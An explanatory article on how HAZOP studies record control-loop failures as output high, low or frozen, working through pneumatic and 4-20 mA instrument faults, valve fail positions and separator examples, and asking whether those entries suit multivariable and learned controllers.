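# Why process HAZOP records control loop failure as output high, low or frozen, and whether learned controllers fit

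## What a HAZOP records when a control loop fails

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured review in which a team goes through a process plant's design section by section and asks how each part could depart from its intended operation. Refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms use the method. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces it to the chemical company ICI, where it began in the 1960s as a way to examine large continuous plants at steady state. The team has to consider failures of automatic controls, and it usually records each one in a few words, stating that the controller's output goes high, goes low, or stays where it was ("frozen").

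Engineers have since built controllers that move several valves at once, some using rules learned from data or by trial and error in simulation. Whether the entries "high", "low" and "frozen" can describe how such a controller fails depends partly on where those entries came from and what they leave out even for a simple controller.

### The parts of a control loop

A separator is a closed vessel that receives a mixture of gas and liquid. The gas leaves at the top, and the liquid collects at the bottom and leaves through an outlet pipe. If the liquid level falls too low, gas escapes through the liquid outlet, and if it rises too high, liquid leaves with the gas. A valve on the liquid outlet keeps the level between these limits. The valve and the instruments that move it form a control loop.

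The loop has three instruments. A level transmitter measures the level and converts it into a standard signal. The controller compares that signal with the setpoint, which is the level the operator wants, and calculates an output from 0 to 100 per cent. The control valve, or final element, moves to the corresponding position. *Process Control Hardware Fundamentals*, a chapter of the textbook *A Real-Time Approach to Process Control*, also counts the process as a component. The process completes the loop, since the valve changes the level and the transmitter measures that change and sends the controller a new signal.

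Kuphaldt (2009), in *Lessons In Industrial Instrumentation*, describes a similar loop for the water in a boiler drum. Pneumatic loops use air pressures from 3 to 15 psi as signals, and analogue electronic loops usually use currents from 4 to 20 mA. A controller output of 3 psi or 4 mA corresponds to a shut valve, 9 psi or 12 mA to a half-open one, and 15 psi or 20 mA to a fully open one. Some valves are reversed and fully open at 4 mA, but on the separator discussed here a high output means an open valve.

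The position the valve needs depends on the load as well as the setpoint. In Kuphaldt's boiler, the feedwater valve is nearly shut when steam demand is low and close to fully open when it is high, with the water at the same level in both cases. Likewise, the separator's level holds steady only when the valve passes as much liquid as comes in. A valve that stays in one position counts as a failure because a position that is right in the morning may be wrong by noon.

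### How a HAZOP proceeds

*HAZOP Guidelines* (New South Wales Department of Planning, 2011) describes a team of about five to eight people, including design engineers and operating staff, under an experienced and independent chairperson. The team works from the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows every pipe, vessel, valve and instrument. For each section of plant, a member first explains the intention, which is what the section is for and how it should run. The chairperson takes the team through a list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "no". Combining a guide word with a process variable gives a deviation, such as "less level". The team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow and which safeguards already exist, then decides whether further action is needed.

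Crawley, in teaching notes for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, works through the steps with a petrol pump. The section is the hose, and its intention is to deliver about 25 litres a minute to a car. "No flow" could come from a closed valve in the nozzle, which would make the pump overheat. "More flow" could come from a distracted driver, who overfills the tank and spills petrol that may catch fire. The team notes the need for a cut-off device but does not design one. Crawley says most actions require someone to "verify" or "assess" a point after the meeting.

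The order of these steps affects how much a team writes about a cause. The New South Wales Department of Planning contrasts HAZOP with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts take each item of equipment in turn and consider what its failure would do. A HAZOP team starts from the deviation and works back to causes, which it has to assume or agree on from judgement and experience. A cause therefore needs only enough detail to explain the deviation. The team also has little time to add more, since Crawley's rule of thumb is two to three hours for a major piece of equipment with all its connections and instruments.

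### A worksheet for the separator

*HAZOP Worksheets* (2014), by the consultancy Kenexis, is a completed example for a high-pressure separator whose liquid flows to a low-pressure one. The first two rows below simplify its entries for the level loop, with illustrative actions. Kenexis has no entry for a frozen valve on this separator, so the third row follows from how the loop works.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
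|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less level | Level loop fails, outlet valve driven open | Vessel loses its liquid; gas passes to the low-pressure separator and may burst it | Separate low-level shutdown; relief valve on the low-pressure separator | Verify that the relief valve can pass the full gas flow |
| More level | Level loop fails, outlet valve driven closed | Vessel overfills; liquid enters the gas line | Separate high-level shutdown, which closes the inlet | Assess what liquid would do to equipment on the gas line |
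| More or less level | Level loop fails, outlet valve frozen | None while the inflow is steady; after a change, either of the consequences above | Both shutdowns | Verify that operators can tell when the valve has stopped responding |

In Kenexis' example, the severity of the failure depends on whether the valve is open or closed. The design pressure is 1,200 psi for the section with the high-pressure separator and 75 psi for the section that leads to the low-pressure separator. Kenexis therefore ranks the safety severity of the open valve at 5 and that of the closed valve at 0, where the only loss is some off-specification product. It ranks the likelihood at 3 in both cases.

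The frozen valve differs from the other two mainly in timing. The level h changes at a rate given by

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / A

where A is the surface area of the liquid. Suppose A is 4 m², the outlet lies half a metre below the normal level, and 40 m³ of liquid an hour enters and leaves through a half-open valve that would pass 80 m³ an hour when fully open. If the valve opens fully, the level falls at 10 metres an hour and gas reaches the outlet in three minutes. If the valve freezes at half open, nothing happens at all until the inflow changes. A drop to 36 m³ an hour then lowers the level at 1 metre an hour, and gas reaches the outlet after half an hour. A rise to 44 m³ an hour would fill the vessel at the same pace. Kenexis lists a slug of more than 90 barrels of liquid as a separate cause of high level, and with a frozen valve a smaller slug could have the same effect.

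The failures in the first two rows of the table have both contributed to accidents. *Low Pressure Separator Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023) describes one at the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 1987. Two valves between a high-pressure and a low-pressure separator opened fully when the operators put them in manual mode. Gas broke through, the low-pressure vessel burst and one man died. The low-level trip was out of service, and the relief valve was too small for the gas, which the first action in the table is meant to check. At Milford Haven in Wales in 1994, a level valve on a distillation column failed closed while the control system showed it as open. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) lists this among the critical factors in an explosion that injured 26 people.

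The Milford Haven valve also shows that a valve's position can differ from what the controller output calls for. Worksheets use both as shorthand for the state of the loop. Kenexis describes a valve as "too much open", while others describe an output that has gone high. These descriptions agree only as long as the valve responds correctly to its signal.

In either wording, the cause column records the state the loop ends up in, but not why or how it got there. Several different faults can produce the same row for an open valve. The transmitter may have stuck at a reading above the setpoint, in which case an ordinary controller keeps opening the valve to bring the reading down until the output reaches 100 per cent. A fault inside the controller may have sent the output straight to 100 per cent while the transmitter was working. The valve may have jammed open while the controller was sending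 0 per cent. The Energy Institute's incident summary *Alarm misinterpretation contributes to prolonged methane release* gives the kind of reason that a worksheet omits. A level valve on a gas plant's inlet separator failed to close, and about 2,300 kg of methane escaped over more than twelve hours. Water had leaked past an ageing seal and corroded the actuator, the device that moves the valve. In worksheet terms, the valve appears to have stayed where it was, with the same consequence as an open valve.

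Baybutt's (2014) *Initiating events, levels of causality, and process hazard analysis* discusses how far back a cause entry should reach, a recognised problem in process hazard analysis. For the separator, the entry can reasonably stop early if the safeguard shares no parts with the loop. A low-level shutdown with its own transmitter and valve responds to the level, whatever moved the outlet valve, so a team can judge it without knowing how the loop failed. If a safeguard shares a part with the loop, the team needs to know which part failed. Kenexis' worksheet marks the operator's response to the level alarm as not independent of the loop failure, which allows for the worse case, a failure of the shared transmitter, without naming it. If the valve has jammed instead, the alarm still works.

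### Multivariable and learned controllers

The level controller reads one measurement and sets one output, whereas a multivariable controller reads several measurements and sets several outputs. On the two separators, it might read both levels, both pressures and the gas flow, and set three or four valves in a single calculation, so that each valve's position depends on all the measurements.

A learned controller is one whose rule for choosing outputs was fitted to data or found by trial in simulation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions on a simulated plant, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts its rule to raise the score. Learned controllers can be multivariable, but they can also move a single valve. Model predictive control, a common multivariable method in refineries, often uses a plant model fitted to test data, but it is not a learned controller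 in this sense because it chooses its outputs by solving an optimisation problem that an engineer has specified.

The effect of a failure also depends on what the controller's outputs are connected to. Some controllers replace the ordinary controllers and set valves directly. Others set the setpoints of ordinary loops, which still move the valves. If a controller that sets valves directly stops, every valve it moves may freeze at once, and the third row of the worksheet applies to all of them. If a controller that sets setpoints stops, each ordinary loop can keep holding the last setpoint it received, so the separator's valve still responds when the inflow changes.

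A bad setpoint differs from a loop failure because an ordinary loop will follow it even when every part of the loop is working. Kuphaldt describes an older safeguard, in which boiler transmitters cover only the band from 40 to 60 per cent of the drum. This helps prevent an operator from emptying or filling the drum by entering a wrong setpoint. The same narrow range would limit a mistaken setpoint from a learned controller.

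### The question and the evidence

The three entries may reflect how older hardware failed, and they may not describe the failures of a learned controller that moves several valves or setpoints. The second doubt applies to programmable systems even without learning. The New South Wales Department of Planning warns that these systems typically have "a different spectrum of failure modes" from those in a conventional HAZOP, and that the failure of one input/output card can disable several control channels at once. It recommends a separate study of the control system, known as a CHAZOP. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) goes further and claims that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. That claim covers computer-intensive plants in general and does not identify which assumptions the three entries contain.

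No known document records who first adopted the entries "high", "low" and "frozen", so their origin has to be inferred from documents and hardware. Descriptions of pneumatic and analogue instruments can show what a lost air supply or a broken wire does to a signal, and valve design practice can show where the valve then goes. If most faults in such hardware ended at either limit or at the last position, the three entries would be a natural summary of them, though this would not prove that HAZOP teams had the hardware in mind.

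Published HAZOP texts show what teams wrote but are a poor guide to what they considered and left out. The New South Wales Department of Planning accepts that most teams can record only their key findings, so the record might omit a frozen valve that looked harmless. Surveys of instrument faults on working plants can give frequencies, but only within the categories the surveyors chose. Incident reports describe the sequence of events that a worksheet omits, but only for failures that ended badly enough to investigate. Evidence about learned controllers has to come from experiments and plant trials. These can show what a controller does with several outputs when a sensor fails or the plant moves outside the controller's training conditions, but simulation results are weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen on a working plant.

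## How pneumatic and analogue transmitters and controllers fail

A pneumatic or analogue instrument sends its signal as the size of an air pressure or an electric current. The pressure or current cannot fall below zero or rise above what the supply provides, so many faults push it to one of those limits. *Introduction to Chemical Process Instrumentation* (Nagy, 1992) dates pneumatic transmitters with a standard signal range to the 1950s and the arrival of microprocessors in process instruments to the late 1970s. ICI began HAZOP between those dates, so the first teams probably studied plants whose control loops were mostly pneumatic or analogue.

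### The flapper, nozzle, relay and bellows

Pneumatic transmitters and controllers use the same basic amplifier. Supply air, usually at 20 to 25 psi, passes through a small fixed orifice into a tube that ends in an open nozzle. A flat plate, the flapper, sits just in front of the nozzle. NPTEL's *Components of a pneumatic controller*, part of an Indian online engineering course, explains that the pressure in the tube rises as the flapper approaches the nozzle, because less air escapes, and falls as the flapper moves away. Movements of a few thousandths of a millimetre are enough to change the pressure. The tube reaches supply pressure if the flapper covers the nozzle and falls to atmospheric pressure if the flapper is far away.

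The tube holds too little air to move a valve, so a relay increases the flow. The nozzle pressure pushes on a diaphragm, which moves a small double-seated valve. When the pressure rises, this valve closes a vent and lets supply air through to the output, and when the pressure falls, it does the reverse. The output therefore rises and falls with the nozzle pressure.

Without feedback, the amplifier would act almost like a switch. A bellows, a corrugated capsule that expands under pressure, makes the output proportional to the input. In a common type of pressure transmitter, the process pressure pushes a bar that moves the flapper towards the nozzle. The output pressure rises and expands the bellows, which pushes the bar back until the two forces balance.

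A controller uses the same parts to compare two pressures. NPTEL's *Types of pneumatic controllers* describes a design in which one bellows receives the measurement, another receives the setpoint, and the two push a beam in opposite directions. The beam moves the flapper, and a third bellows feeds back the output. If the output rises when the measurement rises, the controller is direct-acting. Swapping the two input connections makes it reverse-acting, so its output falls when the measurement rises. An engineer chooses the action to suit the process, and it then stays the same. The separator's level controller is direct-acting, because a high level has to open the outlet valve. A furnace controller is usually reverse-acting, because a high temperature has to reduce the fuel.

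Many controllers have another bellows for reset (integral) action. Emerson's *4194A, B, and C Controllers* (2022), a manual for a family of pneumatic controllers, shows air reaching this reset bellows through a narrow adjustable valve. The reset bellows opposes the feedback bellows and slowly moves the flapper further in the direction of the original change. The output keeps moving as long as the measurement differs from the setpoint.

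### Blocked nozzles, leaks and lost air

The effect of most faults in this mechanism follows from what they do to the nozzle pressure.

| Fault | Nozzle pressure | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked nozzle | Rises to supply pressure | Full |
| Clogged orifice | Falls, because no air replaces what escapes | Zero |
| Leak in the nozzle tubing | Falls by an amount that depends on the leak | Zero, or unable to reach full |
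| Lost supply air | Falls to atmospheric pressure | Zero |
| Relay stuck with its supply port open | May be normal | Full |

Emson's troubleshooting chart lists a controller that "remains at full output" and one that "remains at zero output". To find the cause of a full output, a technician moves the flapper clear of the nozzle, which should bring the output down to zero. If the output stays at supply pressure, the technician loosens the nut on the nozzle tubing to let the air out. If the output then falls to zero, this indicates a blocked nozzle. If it still stays at supply pressure, this indicates a problem with the relay.

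The same faults can occur in a transmitter. According to *analysis of practical pneumatic instruments*, Foxboro, a large instrument maker, used one design of relay in virtually all its pneumatic instruments. A failed relay in a controller sends a false command to the valve, while one in a transmitter sends a false measurement to the controller, which moves the valve in response. A fault in the transmitter can therefore have the opposite effect on the valve from the same fault in the controller. If the level transmitter on the separator loses its air, its signal falls, the controller receives the signal for an empty vessel, and the outlet valve closes. If the transmitter's nozzle is blocked, the signal rises and the valve opens.

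### Live zero

A standard pneumatic signal begins at 3 psi, and a standard analogue current at 4 mA, so that a dead line differs from a genuine reading of zero. Both scales are linear, as *Basics of Pneumatic Instruments* shows for air, so a pressure P in psi or a current I in mA corresponds to

reading = (P − 3) / 12 × 100 per cent

reading = (I − 4) / 16 × 100 per cent

With no air, P is 0 and the reading is −3/12, or minus 25 per cent of span. With no current, I is 0 and the reading is −4/16, also minus 25 per cent. The two agree because the top of each range is five times the bottom. Foxboro also made transmitters with a range of 10 to 50 mA, which appear in a safety notice from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. That range has the same ratio, so a dead line again reads minus 25 per cent.

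Nagy contrasts live-zero ranges with "true zero" ranges such as 0 to 20 mA. On a true-zero range, a cut wire reads exactly 0 per cent, so an operator cannot tell a broken signal from an empty tank.

Signals can also go above the top of the scale. A transmitter with a blocked nozzle and a 20 psi supply can send almost 20 psi, or nearly 142 per cent of span. An operator looking at a gauge could recognise either this reading or minus 25 per cent as impossible, but an ordinary analogue controller has no part that makes this check. It subtracts the reading from the setpoint and responds to the difference, so it treats minus 25 per cent as a very low measurement.

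A live zero also does not reveal a partial loss of signal. If a leak reduces a 9 psi signal to 6 psi, the reading falls from 50 to 25 per cent, which is a normal value.

### Lost air on a furnace

In 1960 Isaac, of the instrument company Foxboro-Yoxall, described what a lost transmitter signal could do to a gas-fired furnace. The paper, *Automatic Control and Instrumentation for Hazardous Processes*, was written for an Institution of Chemical Engineers symposium. The furnace's pneumatic temperature transmitter sends 3 psi at the bottom of its temperature range and 15 psi at the top. An air failure can be local, so Isaac supposed that the transmitter loses its air while the fuel valve still has a supply. The signal falls to that of a very cold furnace, and the controller raises the fuel until the burners are at maximum. Isaac warned that this could damage the heater irreparably.

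The valve and controller work correctly throughout. The valve has a spring that would close it if its own air failed, but the spring gives no protection because the valve still has air.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's design guide *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) gives a similar example, in which a high-temperature alarm takes its signal from the same transmitter as the controller. When the signal is lost, the controller raises the temperature and the alarm does not sound. Like the separator's level alarm, it is therefore no safeguard against loss of that signal.

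LANL points out that a low-signal alarm detects only an abrupt loss of signal. During a gradual loss, the controller keeps adding heat to hold the reading at the setpoint. If a transmitter with a 200°F span has drifted down by 10 per cent of span, the reading looks normal while the process is 20°F too hot. No alarm on that signal can detect the error, so LANL recommends a second alarm circuit connected directly to the sensor.

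Isaac and LANL both recommend a reverse-acting transmitter, which sends 15 psi at the lowest temperature and 3 psi at the highest. A lost signal then registers as an overheated furnace, so the controller cuts the fuel and the high-temperature alarm sounds. The controller has to be direct-acting to match. On a differential-pressure transmitter, a technician can reverse the signal by swapping the two pressure connections and adjusting the zero.

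LANL's general rule is to use a reverse-acting sensor where a high value is dangerous and a direct-acting one where a low value is dangerous. For the separator, that means the ordinary direct-acting transmitter. If its signal is lost, the outlet valve closes and the vessel overfills, which Kenexis ranked as far less severe than emptying it.

A reverse-acting temperature transmitter can still send the burners to maximum if its nozzle becomes blocked, because the signal rises to that of a cold furnace. It is the better choice for a furnace only if loss of air is more likely than a blocked nozzle. LANL's guide excludes faults inside instruments, and neither it nor Isaac compares how often the two faults occur.

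A controller can also drive its output to a limit when no instrument has failed. Isaac describes a gas-fired heater whose coil bursts. Fluid stops flowing past the thermometer, the measured temperature falls, and the controller opens the gas valve wide.

### Open and short circuits in a 4–20 mA loop

In a two-wire loop, the same pair of wires powers the transmitter and carries its signal. The transmitter regulates the current, and the receiver measures the voltage it produces across a resistor. A cut wire, a loose terminal or a failed power supply stops the current, so the receiver reads minus 25 per cent. A Wika pressure transmitter manual lists open wiring, reversed wiring and a failed power supply as causes of the same symptom, "no output".

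A short circuit between the two wires has the opposite effect, because current can bypass the transmitter. With a 24-volt supply and 250 ohms in the rest of the loop, the current would rise to 96 mA, nearly five times the top of the range. LANL describes circuits that use a fuse to interrupt this current or resistors to limit it. If the fuse blows, the reading changes from far too high to minus 25 per cent, so one fault can push the controller first one way and then the other.

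A partial short is harder to detect. If moisture between the terminals lets 2 mA leak past the transmitter, the reading rises by 12.5 per cent of span and usually stays within the valid range. LANL notes that its protective circuit does not cover this fault.

A four-wire transmitter has one pair of wires for power and another for signal. A short across the signal pair diverts current from the receiver, so the reading falls. LANL concludes that an open circuit, short circuit or earth fault on either pair causes a loss of signal. A short between a power wire and a signal wire could produce a falsely high reading, but LANL considers this unlikely.

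The wires from the controller to the valve can also fail. If they break, the controller's output may still be 60 per cent while the valve receives no signal and moves to the position its spring determines.

### Failed thermocouples and burnout drive

A thermocouple is two wires of different metals joined at the tip. It produces a small voltage that depends on temperature, about 4 millivolts at 100°C for a common nickel-alloy type in Nagy's table. Inst Tools' *Thermocouples Burnout detection* states that thermocouples most often fail by going open circuit, or "burning out". The instrument's input is then unconnected and may pick up electrical noise from motors and power lines, so its reading could be almost anything.

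Burnout drive makes the reading from a broken thermocouple predictable. Control and Instrumentation's *What is Thermocouple Burnout?* explains that the instrument sends a very small current through the thermocouple. An intact thermocouple has a low resistance, so the current hardly affects the reading. A current of 0.1 microamps through 10 ohms adds 0.001 millivolts, or about 0.02 degrees. If the thermocouple breaks, the current has no path through it and drives the input to one end of its range. The designer chooses upscale burnout, which gives a high reading, or downscale burnout, which gives a low one. Heating systems generally use upscale burnout because a high reading makes the controller reduce the heat.

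In 1960, Isaac described such a device on controllers that closed the fuel valve if a thermocouple burned through. Designers were therefore already making erratic faults end at a known limit before HAZOP became established. The terms "high" and "low" thus describe partly how engineers designed loops to fail and partly how loops failed on their own.

If a thermocouple's two wires short together partway along, they form a new junction, and the instrument reads the temperature at that point. Burnout drive does not detect this, because the circuit is still complete. The reading may be too low by any amount, depending on where the wires touch.

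Omron's *What Happens To The Control Output When The Sensor Of E5C2 Temperature Controllers Fails?* covers nine sensor faults on a simple temperature controller. In eight of them, the output goes on or off. In the ninth, a short between two leads of a resistance thermometer, control continues with an error in the reading. Whether the output goes on or off depends on the sensor as well as the fault. For example, an open circuit turns the output off with a thermocouple but on with a thermistor, a temperature-dependent resistor. Because Omron classifies the output mainly as on or off, its entries are weak evidence about controllers that can hold a valve at any position.

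Some later instruments respond differently to a failed input. The *DR4300 Circular Chart Recorder Product Manual* (2003) describes a recorder that can also control a process. With upscale burnout selected, its control calculation uses the over-range reading. With no burnout selected, the factory setting, the recorder applies a preset "failsafe" output when the input fails. *False Spike Leads to Expensive Shutdowns*, a manufacturer's page, describes a temperature transmitter that holds its last output when it first detects an open circuit. It drives the signal downscale only after confirming the fault, so a momentary false spike does not shut down the plant.

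### Fault currents and NAMUR NE 43

Transmitters with microprocessors can detect some of their own faults and report them by sending a current outside the measuring range. Manufacturers initially chose different values for this current, so a receiver could not always tell a fault from a slightly over-range measurement. Inst Tools gives examples of 3.75 mA and 3.6 mA for low fault signals, and 21.75 mA and 23 mA for high ones.

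NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, addressed this in its recommendation NE 43. Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* reproduces the limits from the 2003 edition. The percentages below follow from the live-zero formula.

| Current | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mA or less | −2.5 per cent or lower | Fault |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | −1.25 to 103.1 per cent | Valid measurement |
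| 21.0 mA or more | 106.25 per cent or higher | Fault |

Texas Instruments (2023) gives the same fault levels, below 3.6 mA and above 21 mA, in its requirements for a transmitter design. Narrow gaps between the bands separate faults from valid measurements. A 3.75 mA fault signal from an older transmitter falls into one of these gaps. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the main changes in the 2021 revision of the recommendation were a safety margin for signal detection in control systems and rules for how a device behaves while starting up.

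Users can often choose the direction of the fault signal. Vaisala's *Default mA output value* describes a concentration-measuring instrument that can be set to go to a low current such as 3.0 mA or a high one such as 22 mA. It does this when it has an electrical fault or when its optical prism is coated or has no sample in front of it. The setting has no effect if the cable breaks, because no current can flow, so a furnace transmitter set to signal faults high would still read low.

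NE 43 standardises the fault signal, but the response depends on the receiving system. A control system that recognises 21 mA as a fault can raise an alarm or stop automatic control. An older analogue controller would read it as 106 per cent and, on the separator, open the outlet valve.

### Stuck readings and integral action

A reading can also freeze while the process changes. Wika's manual describes a transmitter whose output is "steady as pressure changes" and gives a blocked pressure port as one possible cause. The signal remains within the valid range, so neither a live zero nor NE 43 reveals the fault. Nagy suggests checking how fast a reading changes and treating no change as a sign of failure, but a simple analogue controller does not do this.

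When a controller has only proportional action, a stuck reading leaves its output stuck too. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Process Controls* explains that such a controller gives the valve one position for each value of the measurement. With a gain of 2 and a normal output of 50 per cent, a reading stuck 2 per cent from the setpoint holds the output at 54 or 46 per cent, depending on the direction of the error.

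A proportional controller accepts this lasting error, called offset, even when all its parts work. Integral action exists to remove it by moving the output until the reading returns to the setpoint. If the reading is stuck, the error never disappears and the output never stops moving until it reaches a limit. For a proportional-integral controller with gain K, reset time T and a constant error e, the output changes at a rate of

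K × e / T

Suppose the gain is 2, the reset time is 5 minutes and the separator's level reading freezes 2 per cent above the setpoint. The output rises by 2 × 2 / 5, or 0.8 per cent a minute. If it starts at 50 per cent, it reaches 100 per cent after 50 / 0.8, or about 63 minutes. If the reading had frozen 2 per cent below the setpoint, the output would have reached zero in the same time.

How fast the output moves depends heavily on the controller's settings. Emerson suggests starting with a reset time of 0.5 minutes for slow processes and 0.05 minutes for fast ones. With a reset time of 0.5 minutes, the output in this example would reach its limit in just over six minutes. In DOE's example of a flow controller, a 5 per cent error moves the output by 0.5 per cent a second. The flow recovers in that example, but if the flowmeter had stuck, the valve would have gone from half open to fully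 open in 100 seconds. DOE notes that once a valve reaches its limit in this way, it stays there until something else reduces the error.

The speed at which the output moves also depends on the size of the error. If the separator's reading freezes only 0.1 per cent from the setpoint, the output takes about 21 hours to reach a limit. If it freezes exactly at the setpoint, the output does not move at all. In both cases, an operator who checked the loop after an hour would see an apparently normal level and a valve that had hardly moved.

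Some controllers have a device to limit "reset windup", the tendency of integral action to drive the output too far when an error persists. On Emerson's controllers, this is a relief valve that opens when the pressures in the feedback and reset bellows differ by about 5 psi. The 2 per cent error creates a difference of only about 0.5 psi, so the valve stays shut and does not prevent the ramp.

The separator may reach a dangerous state well before the output reaches its limit. With the dimensions and flows used earlier, each minute of the ramp adds 0.64 m³ an hour to the outflow. The level falls slowly at first and then faster, and gas reaches the outlet after about 19 minutes, when the valve is 65 per cent open. If the valve opened fully at once, gas would reach the outlet in three minutes. A worksheet that records both cases as "valve driven open" gives the right consequence, but it does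 not show that operators have six times as long to respond to the ramp or that the valve need not be fully open.

### Where the output can come to rest

These mechanisms suggest why three entries (high, low and frozen) could describe so many faults. A single controller's output can only rise or fall, and it has a limit in each direction. Because the controller's action is fixed, a false reading above the setpoint always moves the output the same way, and integral action keeps it moving while the false reading persists. The output can stay at an intermediate value if a part jams or the loop is in manual. Emerson's manual station, for instance, replaces the controller's output with air from a hand-set regulator, which stays at the pressure the operator set.

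Even some simple instruments are exceptions. A proportional controller with a low gain may stop short of an output limit after losing its signal. With a gain of 0.5, a mid-range setpoint and a normal output of 50 per cent, a reading of minus 25 per cent moves the output only to 87.5 or 12.5 per cent. A preset failsafe output may also lie anywhere in the range.

Emerson's troubleshooting chart lists eight symptoms, of which only full output and zero output correspond directly to high and low. The others include a process that cycles about the setpoint, control at the wrong value and a loss of reset action. Their causes are just as ordinary, such as a pointer rubbing on its cover, a leaking bellows or a plugged reset valve. The chart is a guide for technicians and does not show how often each symptom occurs or how dangerous it is. Still, a worksheet that allows only high, low and frozen has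 no entry for a signal that drifts, a loop that responds too slowly or an output that cycles.

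## Where control valves go when air or signal is lost

A fault in a transmitter or controller affects the process only through the valve. The valve can also lose its own air or signal while the other instruments work normally. Designers usually decide in advance what it should do then, and they can make most valves open, close or stay where they are. These options resemble the HAZOP entries "high", "low" and "frozen", but they cover only the loss of air or signal at the valve.

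### Springs, diaphragms and pistons

Emerson's *Control Valve Handbook* (2023) describes the spring-and-diaphragm actuator as the type engineers most often specify, because it is simple and dependable. Air pushes on one side of a flexible diaphragm and a spring pushes back. A stem connects the diaphragm to the plug inside the valve, and the plug moves until the two forces balance. If P is the air pressure, A the area of the diaphragm, F the spring's initial force and k its stiffness, the stem's travel is

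x = (P × A − F) / k

Suppose the diaphragm has an area of 100 square inches, and the spring starts with a force of 300 pounds and gains 600 pounds for each inch of travel. The stem begins to move at 3 psi, travels 1 inch at 9 psi and reaches its full travel of 2 inches at 15 psi. If the air fails, nothing opposes the spring, so it returns the stem to its stop from any position and holds it there with a force of 300 pounds.

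This works only if the spring is strong enough to overcome friction in the packing that seals the stem and, sometimes, the force of the fluid on the plug. Emerson's method for sizing actuators includes both.

Most valves close when the stem moves down. If air pushes the stem down, the valve is air-to-close, and its spring opens it when the air fails, so engineers also call it fail-open. If air pushes the stem up, the valve is air-to-open, and its spring closes it when the air fails, so engineers also call it fail-closed. Some valve bodies open when the stem moves down, which reverses both results, but *Valve Failure Modes*, a page from an online instrumentation textbook, describes these as less common. A high output opens the separator's outlet valve, so the valve is air-to-open and fails closed.

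A double-acting piston actuator usually has no spring and uses air to move the valve in both directions. If the air fails, the actuator can't move the valve, so the valve tends to stay where it is. *Valve Failure Modes* notes that the fluid may still push an unbalanced plug slowly in one direction, which engineers call drift. Electric actuators typically stop in their last position when they lose power.

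A valve with a spring can stay in its last position only if another device traps the air in the actuator. If that air leaks away, the spring moves the valve. Emerson describes switching valves that trap the air when the supply fails. It also describes trip systems for pistons, which act when the supply falls below a set pressure and, depending on the design, either lock the piston in place or drive it to one end with air from a reserve tank. "Fail-last" is therefore an added feature on a spring-and-diaphragm actuator, while an electric actuator does it by default.

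### Marks on plant drawings

The piping and instrumentation diagram that a HAZOP team works from normally shows each control valve's fail position. A drawing legend from Hanford, a US nuclear site, uses FO for fail open, FC for fail closed and FL for fail last. DOE's *Reading Engineering P&IDs* (1993) calls fail last "fail-as-is".

Other drawings show an arrow on the valve's stem. For the usual type of body, an arrow pointing away from the body means fail open and an arrow pointing towards it means fail closed. Instrumentation Tools' *Control Valves in P&ID* also shows two lines across the stem for a valve that locks in its last position, and one line for a valve whose fail position is indeterminate. "High, low or frozen" has no equivalent for an indeterminate position.

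These marks typically show only what a valve does when it loses a utility such as air or electricity, according to AIChE's *What if that "fail open" valve fails closed?* (2020), a safety bulletin for plant staff.

### Choosing a fail position

A heater's fuel valve should normally fail closed, because a furnace without fuel cools down, while one with too much fuel may burn out its tubes. By the same reasoning, Spirax Sarco, which makes steam equipment, recommends that steam valves fail closed and cooling valves fail open. LANL likewise chooses an air-to-open valve, which fails closed, for a heat exchanger that uses steam, and an air-to-close valve, which fails open, for one that uses refrigerant.

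A fuel valve that fails closed can still be dangerous if it reopens as soon as its air returns. Isaac warned that even a momentary interruption of fuel can put out a furnace's flame, after which the furnace rapidly fills with an explosive mixture. Isaac also described an interlock that keeps the fuel off after a flame failure until an operator resets it, which allows time to purge the furnace and light the pilot flames.

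A cooling-water valve on a reactor whose contents give off heat should normally fail open. Too much cooling may slow the reaction or spoil a batch, but too little may let the temperature run away. *Valve Failure Modes* works through a similar choice for the cooling system of a large engine, and the same steps apply to the reactor:

1. Choose an air-to-close valve, so that the spring opens it when the air fails.
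2. Set the converter between the controller and the valve to turn a low current into a low air pressure, so that a broken wire also opens the valve.
3. Make the controller direct-acting, so that a lost measurement lowers its output.
4. Make the transmitter reverse-acting, so that a hotter reactor lowers the signal and opens the valve further.

A lost signal anywhere in this loop opens the valve. As on the furnace, a blocked nozzle has the opposite effect, which is dangerous. *Valve Failure Modes* bases its choices on broken wires and loose connections because it treats them as the most likely faults.

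This design also makes the HAZOP entry "output high" ambiguous. A 4 mA signal now opens the valve fully, and 20 mA shuts it. *Valve Failure Modes* recommends reversing the operator's display so that 100 per cent still means fully open. "Output high" could therefore mean a shut valve if the team meant the current, or an open one if it meant the display. On the reactor, a shut valve causes a loss of cooling, while an open one usually causes only a cold batch. A team can avoid the confusion by recording the valve's position.

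### Isaac's warning about stay-put devices

Some valves are unsafe both fully open and fully shut. Isaac's example was a valve on the gas collector main of a battery of coke ovens, which heat coal without air and collect the gas it gives off. Isaac did not explain why, but presumably a shut valve would let pressure build up until gas escaped from the ovens, while a wide-open one could draw air into them. For such cases, Isaac suggested a safety lock or "stay-put" mechanism, which holds the valve where it is when the air fails.

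Isaac also warned that these devices are not entirely safe. A lock can hold the valve only in the position it had when the air failed. The conditions that lead to a failure are often exceptional, so the valve may have been in an extreme position to correct for a disturbance. A power cut, for example, could upset the process and soon afterwards stop the air compressor.

In the separator, a valve locked in its last position can let gas reach the outlet almost as fast as a fully open valve would. Suppose a slug of liquid arrives, the controller opens the outlet valve to 95 per cent, and a lock then holds it there. When the slug has passed and the inflow returns to 40 m³ an hour, the valve can still pass 76 m³ an hour. The level then falls from its normal height at (76 − 40) / 4, or 9 metres an hour, and gas reaches the outlet in just over three minutes.

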